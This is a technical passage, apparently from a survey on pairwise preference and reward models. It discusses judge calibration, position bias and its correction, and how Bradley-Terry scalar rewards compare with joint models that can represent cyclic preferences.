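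A reasoning model takes considerably more compute than an A/B model because it generates its analysis token by token, while an A/B model reads the texts in one run and outputs one token. Taking the majority of sixteen verdicts per pair raised the larger RRM's overall score from 91.2 to 91.9 but required sixteen times as much generation. Liu, Yao and colleagues name inference time as PairJudge RM's main limitation. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), long critiques sampled many times can account for a large share of the compute in each reinforcement learning step.

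Successors from 2026 mostly add structure to the comparison. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge use a rubric to compare two responses in both orders, and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses several verifiers per match. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a test of chess validity, every tournament format tested did much better than methods that don't compare candidates in pairs. A diagnostic run compared all 28 pairs among eight candidates, using five verifiers per pair, which took 140 verdicts per problem.

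Comparing responses in pairs isn't always worth the extra computation. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader that scored each proof alone, given plenty of context about the problem, picked better proofs than pairwise selection at every number of candidates tested.

### Votes instead of probabilities

In a reasoning comparator, the verdict depends on the analysis that comes before it. Once the text has concluded that the first response is better, the probability of the token A is close to 1, even if another attempt would have reached the opposite conclusion. The probability of interest averages over all the analyses z that the model might write:

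P(y ≻ y′ | x) = Σ_z P(z | x, y, y′) × P(A | x, y, y′, z)

There are too many possible texts to compute this sum, so developers usually sample k analyses and count the votes. If the true value is 0.73, an estimate from 16 votes has a standard error of about 0.11. A unanimous vote gives an estimate of exactly 0 or 1, and therefore an infinite preference score, unless the developer smooths the counts.

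Taking more votes only partly solves the problem, because the vote share measures how consistently the model reaches a verdict, which can differ from how often people would agree with it. RRM's training reward increases this difference. Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A, and the model picks A in a fraction q of its attempts. Its expected reward is 0.4q − 0.2, which is highest when q = 1. A perfectly trained model would therefore pick A every time, giving A a vote share of 100% instead of 60%.

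*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a paper on an Indian language model, describes a 26-billion-parameter judge that outputs a helpfulness score for each response and a relative ranking. The judge's reward includes +4 for picking the correct response and a penalty that grows with the distance between its outputs and the labels. In 78% of cases, all the verdicts sampled for a pair chose the same response. The training method learns from differences in reward within such a group, so a reward for the correct choice alone would have given the judge nothing to learn from in those cases. The penalty still favored outputs closer to the labels. However, it trains the judge to match rating gaps rather than preference probabilities.

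Judges that developers prompt without further training can be more accurate when they don't write out their reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares taking the most probable verdict token with averaging over the verdict options, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges used the average, those without written reasoning beat those with it in 30 of 40 cases. This is likely because reasoning pushes the token probabilities towards 0 or 1, so averaging adds little information.

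### Calibration

A preference model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs where it gives the first response a 0.8 probability of winning, that response should win about 80% of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, since a model that turned every 0.6 into 0.99 would still pick the same winners.

Calibration matters when a method averages the model's probabilities. LiPO, for example, labels each of eight responses with its average probability of winning. Suppose a response's true probabilities of beating three rivals are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.47. A model that multiplies every preference score by seven would give about 0.94, 0.94 and 0, which average 0.63. It would still pick the right winner of each pair, but it would make a below-average response look better than average.

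The standard measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its observed win rate, weighted by the number of pairs in the bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every pair in both orders with opposite labels, so the result doesn't depend on which response came first.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs. It compares the probability of the verdict token with a probability that the judge states in words:

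| Range of predictions | Token probability: mean | A actually won | Stated probability: mean | A actually won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The unweighted average gap between predicted probability and observed win rate is 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. In the top bin, the token probability of 0.98 corresponds to a preference score of 3.9, but the observed win rate of 0.61 corresponds to a score of only 0.45. These results come from a prompted judge. Fine-tuning on A/B labels should improve calibration because its loss penalises inaccurate probabilities, but the SLiC-HF, LiPO, Nash learning and RLHF Workflow experiments measured accuracy, not calibration.

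Token probabilities can become extreme after a model writes out its reasoning. The pointwise critic, an alternative to PairJudge RM, gave two correct and nearly identical solutions to a hexagon problem probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.9999 of being correct.

Temperature scaling, which fits the scale of the scores on held-out comparisons, can correct general overconfidence. It can't fix the 0.6–0.8 row for token probabilities, where the favoured response won only 36% of the time, although that bin may contain few pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains the judge to predict the share of people who prefer a response, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. With either method, calibration depends on the responses used for fitting. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stresses that a reward for reinforcement learning has to stay calibrated as the policy changes, because the responses being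 judged change with it.

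## Why the order of the two responses matters and how to cancel it

Swapping two responses should only flip the sign of the preference score, and with a scalar reward model it always does. With a transformer that reads both responses in sequence, swapping them can also change the size of the score or which response it favours, an effect called position bias.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

Most operations in a transformer don't depend on position. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of order to two components, position encodings and causal attention. Position encodings give attention each token's position. A model needs this information to follow word order within a response, but it also shows which response came first.

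Causal attention lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. In an A/B model, the vectors for the second response can therefore include information about the first, but not the reverse. The final token, which produces the verdict, has access to both responses but in different forms.

Wang and colleagues had a model answer questions from a list of documents and found that causal attention generally favoured distant text, while rotary position encoding, the most popular kind, favoured nearby text. These opposing biases may be why some judges lean towards the first response and others towards the second.

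PairRM's encoder attends in both directions, so it has no causal asymmetry. But the two responses still have different position encodings and different marker tokens in front of them. An A/B model can also be biased toward the letter A, which favors whichever response has that label.

### Separating preference from position

Let f(i, j) be the raw score when response i comes first and response j second, with positive values favouring i. Any such score is the sum of two parts:

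f(i, j) = g(i, j) + b(i, j)

g(i, j) = [f(i, j) − f(j, i)] / 2

b(i, j) = [f(i, j) + f(j, i)] / 2

Swapping i and j flips the sign of g and leaves b unchanged. The genuine part, g, can therefore serve as a preference score. The positional part, b, is a bonus for coming first, or a penalty if it is negative.

Suppose f(A, B) = 0.9 and f(B, A) = 0.3. With A first, the model gives A a 0.71 probability of winning. With B first, it gives B a 0.57 probability. These add up to 1.28 instead of 1 because the model favours whichever response comes first. The positional part of the score is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Removing it leaves a genuine score of (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3 in favour of A, so the probability that A is preferred is σ(0.3), or about 0.57.

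The winner changes with the order whenever b is larger than g in absolute value. Position bias therefore mostly affects close pairs. The bias can vary from pair to pair, so subtracting one average bonus from every score removes only some of it.

The genuine part, g, doesn't depend on order, but it can still contain errors. If a model overrates long answers, that error is in g, and swapping the responses won't remove it.

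### How position bias creates cycles

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so that A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.3 and A beats C by 0.6. A model gets these margins exactly right but adds 0.7 to whichever response comes first. A developer runs each pair once:

| Order shown | True margin for the first response | Raw score with the bonus | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 | 1.0 | A |
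| B, then C | 0.3 | 1.0 | B |
| C, then A | −0.6 | 0.1 | C |

The verdicts form a cycle, although the underlying preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Reversing all three orders produces the opposite cycle. The three pairs can be ordered in eight ways in total, and because the first response always wins here, two of the eight give a cycle. Running each pair in both orders and taking the genuine part recovers the margins of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6.

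A cycle in the verdicts is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences if each pair was judged in only one order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias contributes to cycles in language-model judges but doesn't explain all of them.

### How often verdicts flip

Jiang and colleagues reported that PairRanker picked the same response in both orders more than 90% of the time. They gave this figure alongside experiments on summarisation and other conventional tasks, so it may not hold for chat. There doesn't seem to be a published rate for PairRM, which was trained on different data and accepts longer texts.

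More recent trained models vary widely in how much response order affects them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested five pairwise models with the responses in the dataset's original order, in reverse and in random order. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, under the two fixed orders. The last column is the gap between the best and worst of the three orders, averaged over six tests.

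| Model | PPE-IFEval, one order | PPE-IFEval, the other order | Average gap over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 | 75.8 | 22.08 |
| RM-R1-7B, built on DeepSeek's distilled model | 52.8 | 54.7 | 6.15 |
| RM-R1-7B, built on Qwen2.5 | 54.8 | 50.4 | 4.58 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 | 67.2 | 2.47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 | 71.0 | 1.27 |

The accuracy of RRM-7B, the smaller Reward Reasoning Model, changed by 46.2 points on PPE-IFEval between the two runs, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed. Small gaps are harder to interpret, because accuracy would stay the same even if every verdict flipped, as long as half went from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

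*AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging the look of generated videos, measures how often swapping the order of two videos changes the verdict. UniRM's verdict, from a trained pairwise reward model, changed on 29.89% of pairs in one video benchmark and 10.44% in another.

Prompted judges can be more sensitive to order. On formal mathematical proofs, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when that proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised theorem prover, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so it picked the first proof almost regardless of content.

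Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models compare school reading texts for difficulty and student essays for quality, and used human ratings to measure how far apart the two texts in each pair were. On the reading texts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. This fits the decomposition, since a fixed bonus matters less as the genuine margin grows.

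The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts disagreed, it picked the first text 97% of the time for the reading texts but only 3% for the essays. A correction fitted on one task could therefore worsen the bias on the other.

Brocai and Becker argue that overall flip rates are a poor measure of how well a judge ranks texts. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the reading-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Both rankings combined the two orders and counted flipped verdicts as ties, and the pairs far apart in the ranking were enough to sort most of the list. This is less reassuring for preference training and best-of-N selection, where candidates often come from the same policy and are similar in quality,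 so more of the comparisons are close.

### Reducing the bias in training

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the order of the responses in each training pair, as in PairRanker's training. Without shuffling, a model could learn that the first response usually wins because the dataset often lists the winner first. When both orders are equally common, the logistic loss is lowest when f(A, B) equals the true preference score and f(B, A) equals its negative, which makes the positional part zero.

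However, shuffling trains the model to get each order right without forcing f(B, A) to equal −f(A, B), so a model with limited data can make different errors in each order. Zhang and colleagues describe the output after shuffling as "still highly asymmetric". This doesn't necessarily conflict with PairRanker's 90%, because a score can change a lot without changing the winner. If f(A, B) = 2.5 and f(B, A) = −0.5, A wins in both orders, but its probability of winning is 0.92 in the first and 0.62 in the second.

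Developers can also train on every pair in both orders. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) does this for an A/B judge with 2.8 billion parameters, and still averages the judge's outputs over the two orders when using it. The disadvantage of training on both orders, as *J4R* (2025) notes, is that it doubles the training set.

A model can favour the first response on some prompts and the second on others, yet choose each half the time overall, so a balanced average doesn't show that individual verdicts are unbiased. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a pairwise reward model for creative writing that favoured the second response after its initial fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50%, but it kept fluctuating between batches until the developers added a weighting to counteract the bias.

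A consistency loss penalizes the positional part directly. For a model with a numerical score, a simple version adds a multiple of [f(i, j) + f(j, i)]² to the training loss. This term is zero only when the two scores are exact opposites. Computing it requires running the model twice on each training pair, but adds no computation when the trained model is used.

Judges that write out their reasoning produce verdicts instead of a smooth score, so their developers reward consistency across the two response orders during reinforcement learning. *J1* (2025) gives a judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a further reward for consistency.

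*J4R* treats the two orders as equivalent starting points and puts their verdicts in one group. Its training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each sampled verdict's reward with the group average. Suppose a judge always picks the first response. If each order has its own group, every verdict in one group is right and every verdict in the other is wrong, so every reward equals its group's average and the judge learns nothing. In a combined group, the correct verdicts score above the average of 0.5, so training reinforces them.

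Explicit consistency training seems to help more than ordinary fine-tuning. *ConsistRM* (2026) counts a judge as correct only if it picks the right response in both orders. By this measure, a standard fine-tuning method improved results by only 1.4 points, while training on labels chosen for consistency improved them substantially more. Rubric-ARM, the most stable model in the table above, was trained by reinforcement learning with the order randomised. Its written criteria may also have helped, since Rubric-RM, which uses such criteria but was trained without reinforcement learning, was already fairly stable.

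None of these methods guarantees exact symmetry on new pairs. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response would make the same choice in either order.

### Running both orders

Developers can remove the positional part from any trained model by running both orders and computing g, which doubles the number of runs per pair. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a paper on judges of generated images, adds an image's log-odds from the two orders. Swapping the images changes only the sum's sign. The sum equals 2g, so it must be halved before the logistic function turns it into a preference probability.

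Averaging probabilities also gives exact symmetry, but the result can differ from averaging scores. Suppose f(A, B) = 8 and f(B, A) = 1. The genuine score is 3.5, which gives A a probability of 0.97. A's probability is 0.9997 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second, and these average 0.63. Averaging scores is right if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If the 8 is an overconfident output, averaging probabilities is safer because one extreme score can't dominate the result.

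*SCOPE* (2026) averages the probabilities from the two orders and uses the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. Entropy is highest when the average is 0.5. This can happen because the model is undecided in both orders or because it strongly favours whichever response comes first, and entropy alone can't distinguish these cases.

The benefit of correcting for position depends on how biased the model is. *LCES* (2025), a paper on essay scoring, reports that Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs from one essay collection when the order was swapped. The correction raised its agreement with human scores from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini's agreement on another collection fell from 0.633 to 0.630.

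Running both orders can also work better than choosing one at random. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found that running both orders reduced non-transitive verdicts by 17% to 44% compared with random order. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, non-transitive verdicts rose slightly. GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences were often close to 0.5, probably because little preference remained once the position bias cancelled out, so small errors could decide the winner.

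### Treating disagreement as a tie

Some models return only a verdict, so there are no scores to average. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule for this case in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. They were ranking documents by relevance to a search query, but it works equally well for responses. The model compares each pair in both orders. If the verdicts agree, the winner gets one point. If they disagree, or the output is unusable, each document gets half a point. Documents are ranked by total points, and tied documents keep their initial order.

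The rule prevents position bias from deciding a comparison, but it also discards information. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the result is a tie, although the genuine part favours A by 0.3. In the three-response example, whichever response comes first wins, so all three pairs are ties and each response gets one point. Averaging the scores would rank A first, B second and C third. With a judge as biased as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, about nine in ten comparisons would end in a tie.

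When scores are available but unreliable, ties may still be the better choice because they depend only on which response wins, not on the size of the score. Qin and colleagues mention weighting the points by the model's probabilities as an alternative. Letting the judge itself declare a tie is a different approach, and Xu and colleagues found that it made position bias worse.

### Networks that are symmetric by design

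Symmetric comparison networks are much older than transformers. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1989) described a network that chose between two backgammon moves by comparing the board positions they led to. It learned from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides, treating the position after each move he chose as better than the positions after the alternatives.

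Tesauro wanted the comparisons to satisfy two conditions. Swapping the boards should exactly invert the output, and the preferences should be transitive. The design used two half-networks, one for each board, with identical weights up to the last step. There, the output weights had the same size but opposite signs. In modern notation, the output is

σ( r(a) − r(b) )

where r is the number each half-network computes for its board. The opposite signs guarantee the inversion. Transitivity follows because the half-networks have no connections between them, which reduces each board to a single number. This is the same structure as a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula.

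On the largest and hardest category of positions, the comparison network matched Tesauro's choice 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier network that scored moves individually. The comparison network had about 300 weights, while the earlier one had 8,000. The networks also differed in their inputs and training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

A joint preference model needs Tesauro's first condition but not the second. Like Tesauro's network, PairRanker applies the same small network to two inputs, one for each response, and subtracts the results. This doesn't guarantee symmetry, because the inputs are vectors from an encoder whose output depends on the order of the responses.

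One general solution is to make the genuine part the model's output during training as well:

F(i, j) = [f(i, j) − f(j, i)] / 2

F is exactly skew-symmetric for any f. It also keeps the attention between responses and can represent cyclic preferences. However, f must run twice per pair, both in training and in use.

Wang and colleagues instead change the attention inside an existing model, without retraining it. Their method, PINE, lets the tokens of each response attend to the other response, and treats the response doing the attending as if it came last. For later tokens, such as those of the verdict, PINE places the response that gets more attention closer to them. These positions don't depend on the input order, and the researchers proved that the output doesn't either. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging, so it saves no time over running both orders. But it produces a single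 analysis and verdict, while running both orders can produce two that conflict.

PINE raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on RewardBench's Reasoning section from 78.9% with shuffled responses to 87.6%. The model's accuracy across the whole benchmark rose by only 1.4 points, and Qwen-1.5-72B's fell by 1.0 point. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found that PINE scored 73.4% on Reasoning and 66.7% overall, while combining both orders scored 69.0% and 65.9%.

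GPM's vector product gives exact symmetry without a second run, at the cost of attention between the two responses.

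## What a joint model can express that a single score cannot

A skew-symmetric model can assign a separate preference score to each pair of responses, which makes N(N − 1)/2 numbers for N responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the count for a scalar model at N − 1, because only the differences between its N rewards matter. For ten responses, that is 45 numbers compared with 9.

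The scalar model has less freedom because its scores must cancel around every loop:

s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) = 0

If each score is a difference of two rewards, the scores around any loop of three responses sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if every loop of three sums to zero, some set of rewards reproduces the whole comparison matrix.

This condition has an effect only when the comparisons form a loop. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so some reward function can match every preference probability exactly. The limits of a scalar score appear when one prompt has three or more responses, as in best-of-N selection.

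### Cycles

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.73. The three preference scores are all 1, so they sum to 3 around the loop. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs right, as the order A, B, C does. The order C, B, A gets only one right.

If judges compare all pairs equally often, minimising the logistic loss gives the three responses in this cycle equal rewards. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted win probabilities have the same sum as its true ones. Each response wins with probability 0.73 against one rival and 0.27 against the other, which sum to 1, as do the two predictions of 0.5 that equal rewards produce. The loss is convex in the rewards, so the only other solutions add the same constant to all three. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, as a model with no information would.

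In practice, small errors in the rewards break the tie. Three of the six possible rankings order two pairs correctly and the other three order only one correctly, so breaking ties at random gives 50% accuracy on average. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on four sets of cyclic preferences and measured accuracies of 50.0%, 61.6%, 62.4% and 62.9%. Three of these results are closer to the ceiling of 66.7% than to 50%, although Zhang and colleagues compare the results to random guessing.

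### Consistent annotators with a cyclic majority

A cycle doesn't require anybody to have inconsistent preferences. In an example that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, three equally large groups of annotators rank the same responses:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose annotators fall into three groups of equal size. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A randomly chosen annotator therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

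Because the best scalar fit is a tie, tiny changes in the annotator pool decide which response gets the highest reward. A comes first if the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of annotators, but B does if they make up 33%, 34% and 33%. The pairwise probabilities differ by at most one percentage point between these two cases, so a joint model's output would barely change. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that optimising a scalar reward can be unstable when people disagree.

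A joint model can represent the majority's cycle, but it doesn't reveal the groups behind it. The probabilities would be the same if every annotator chose at random, with a 2/3 chance of following the cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons. A developer who knows each annotator's group can also reproduce the cycle by training one scalar reward model for each of the three groups and averaging their predicted probabilities. Condorcet's example is therefore an argument against one score shared by everybody, not against scalar scores in general.

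A model can also give each response a random score with its own distribution, like a die with unusual numbers on its faces. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) discusses four such dice, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3, with the last beating the first. But independent random scores can represent only weak cycles. With three responses, at least one of the three win probabilities must be 0.618 or lower, and however long the cycle is, at least one must be 0.75 or lower. Condorcet's groups exceed the limit for three responses because the same annotator judges both responses in a pair, so the scores aren't independent. Normally distributed scores can't produce cycles, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

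### Transitive preferences that don't add up

Preferences can break the loop condition without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds along the chain, so A must beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

If judges in fact prefer A to C with probability 0.9, no set of rewards fits all three pairs. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit places adjacent rewards 0.76 apart and predicts 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82. The model picks the preferred response in every pair but gets every probability wrong. The older Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, also predicts 0.69 for A against C from the other two pairs. A curve chosen to fit these three numbers could do so, but it would impose the same rule on every other set of responses.

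A scalar fit can also pick the wrong winner when preferences are transitive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe games in which one player narrowly beats two others, and the second player beats the third by a wide margin. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, the best fit is as follows:

| Comparison | True probability | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
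|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B beats C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A beats both rivals, but B gets the highest reward. When every pair is compared equally often, the rewards rank responses by average win rate, which is 0.70 for B and 0.55 for A. B may still be a reasonable choice, since it does better against a randomly chosen rival. But a developer who wants the response that beats each rival directly can't identify it from the rewards.

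Changing the curve doesn't help because, as Fang and colleagues explain, all models based on reward differences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. In the table, that would be at least 0.95 instead of 0.55.

### Judgments that depend on the pair

Responses to a mathematics problem could easily produce this pattern. Suppose B and C are the same solution, except that C has a sign error in one line, while A uses a different method. A judge comparing B with C sees the line that differs, checks it and nearly always picks B. When the judge compares A with C, no single line stands out, so the judge may miss the error and choose on clarity, where A is slightly better. The error then hurts C much more in the comparison with B than in the comparison with A, and a single score for C can't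 express that difference.

This misfit comes from the judge's limited attention. A judge who checked every line would find the error in both comparisons, and a score for correctness might then be enough. If the developer wants correct answers, matching the original judge's probabilities more closely isn't obviously an improvement.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses in the dataset come from two independent sources. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. If the winning source produces y three times as often as the losing source does, and both produce y′ equally often, y beats y′ with odds of 3 to 1.

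When a good response is made by editing a bad one, the two responses are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit such data. Dependence is only a warning sign, because preferences from dependent pairs can still happen to fit the model.

### Why a scalar fit depends on the sampled pairs

Suppose a policy generates both responses in every training pair, and a single-score model is fitted to those pairs with the logistic loss. With unlimited data, the model correctly predicts each response's average win rate against that policy, but it may still get individual pairs wrong. Munos and colleagues prove that if it does, training on pairs from some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions would lead to different reward gaps between responses.

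The cycle with probabilities of 0.73 shows how large the effect can be. In the table below, the policy generates one response 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. The judges' preferences are the same in every row.

| Most common response | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (all equally common) | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| A | 0 | −0.38 | 0.38 | C |
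| B | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | A |
| C | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | B |

The response that beats the most common one gets the highest reward. When A is the most common, the fitted model predicts that C beats B with probability 0.68, although the true figure is 0.27. It correctly predicts C's average win rate against the policy, which is 0.59. Uneven sampling may also explain why three of Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models scored above 50%, since a model that assigns unequal rewards can predict two pairs of a cycle correctly.

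A scalar reward model's dependence on the responses it was fitted to does the most harm when a developer keeps using the model after the policy has changed. Rewards fitted to the current policy's responses predict win rates against that policy, but as training makes other responses more common, those predictions can become wrong even with perfect data. Munos and colleagues therefore expect scalar reward models to need retraining after each round, while a joint model can keep what it has learned and add new comparisons. Limited data makes this advantage smaller in practice.

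Pukdee and colleagues tested part of this account on two synthetic sets of preferences, one that fits the Bradley-Terry model and one that doesn't. They designed both to have the same best-fitting rewards. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second, so more data didn't remove the misfit. The experiment didn't vary the mix of sampled pairs for the second set, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the sampling effect is in real preference data.

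### Cycles and concave likelihoods

Statisticians like the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to fit. Its log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Makhijani and Ugander proved that a model which describes each item by its own parameters can't have a concave log-likelihood if it can represent cycles.

This is a shortened version of their proof. Let f(a, b) be the probability that an item with parameters a beats an item with parameters b. If f is log-concave, its value at the average of several inputs is at least the geometric mean of its values at those inputs. Suppose f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all 0.73. The average of these three inputs is (m, m), where m is the average of a, b and c, so log-concavity requires f(m, m) to be at least 0.73. But two identical items must each win half the time, so f(m, m) is 0.5. A log-concave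 f therefore cannot produce all three probabilities.

Makhijani and Ugander's abstract extends the theorem to "any parametric model", which is too broad. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) treat the preference scores as the parameters, one for each pair. The log-likelihood is concave in these scores, and the model can represent cycles. The theorem doesn't apply because the parameters belong to pairs instead of items. To prevent overfitting, Lee and Chen limit the nuclear norm of the score matrix (the sum of its singular values), which favours matrices built from a few simple patterns. However, the method covers only items in the data, so it can't score a newly written response.

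The result matters little when choosing between neural preference models. The log-likelihood of a scalar reward network isn't concave in its weights either, so developers already work without the guarantee. Its absence also did no visible harm in Makhijani and Ugander's experiments, where five fitting runs per model reached almost the same likelihood.

### The cost of extra freedom

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a more flexible model fits more noise without learning anything further about preferences. Suppose judges compare ten equally good responses, with 100 comparisons for each pair. A flexible model that estimates s(A, B) from that pair alone has a standard error of 0.20. The Bradley-Terry model also uses indirect evidence, such as how A and B each did against C, which reduces the standard error to about 0.09. Both estimates are centred on the true score.

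Lee and Chen's results on games show both sides of this trade-off. On professional tennis, the Bradley-Terry model predicted 65.8% of held-out matches correctly, and their more general model 65.2%. On the strategy game StarCraft II, where some strategies counter others, the general model reached 76.6% and the Bradley-Terry model 71.3%. The general model's loss on tennis, where its flexibility wasn't needed, was much smaller than its gain on StarCraft II, but two games are a small sample, and neither involves text.

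Some models keep the rewards and add a cyclic remainder. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does this for win-loss data and includes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as a special case. With three responses, the remainder is a single number, one third of the loop's sum. It is 1 in the cycle above and −0.46 in the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9.

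These calculations don't carry over directly to language models, which share what they learn across prompts. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the pairwise model still did slightly better than the scalar one, so any extra variance was too small to cancel its advantages.

### Expressive power and side-by-side reading

Representing cyclic preferences and reading two responses together are separate abilities. GPM can represent cycles, because with enough dimensions its vectors can represent any skew-symmetric matrix of scores, but it reads each response separately. A cross-encoder has both abilities, and reading the responses side by side can improve its accuracy even when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

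A scalar model would score 100% on RewardBench if it gave the better response in every test pair a reward of 1 and the worse one a reward of 0, so a scalar model's mistakes on this benchmark can't be due to its inability to represent cyclic preferences. In the RLHF Workflow experiment, the pairwise model's lead on Reasoning probably comes more from reading both solutions together than from representing cycles, although the training settings also differed.

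With a base model of 2 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues report an average RewardBench score of 82.3% for GPM and 74.9% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The GPM figures are slightly inflated because they are the best of four vector sizes. GPM doesn't read responses side by side, and the benchmark doesn't require cyclic preferences, so the gain must come from something else, perhaps from vectors being easier to train than a single number.

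To check which ability a particular joint model relies on, a developer can score every pair among several responses to the same prompt, in both orders to cancel position bias, and then fit one reward per response to the resulting matrix. If those rewards predict held-out judgments as well as the full matrix does, the joint model's advantage comes from how it reads the responses, and a single score per response can express its preferences.

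## Embedding responses as vectors that can form cycles

GPM runs its network on one response at a time, as a scalar reward model does. It can represent cycles only because of the formula it uses to combine the two responses' vectors, and that formula is older than language models.

### Earlier vector models

In the early 1980s, Peter Fishburn developed skew-symmetric bilinear utility, a theory of choice between lotteries (gambles with known odds). The theory uses a function of two lotteries that is positive when a person prefers the first, rather than giving each lottery its own utility. The function multiplies the first lottery's list of probabilities by a skew-symmetric matrix and then by the second lottery's list, so swapping the lotteries flips its sign. The theory allows preferences to form a cycle, in which a person prefers lottery p to q, q to r, and r to p.

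Chen and Joachims used a similar formula for games in 2016. Their blade-chest model gives each player one vector for attack, the blade, and one for defence, the chest. Player a's score against player b is

s(a, b) = a_blade · b_chest − b_blade · a_chest

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, merged each player's two vectors into one and added a term for strength that doesn't depend on the opponent:

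s(a, b) = aᵀΣb + aᵀΓa − bᵀΓb

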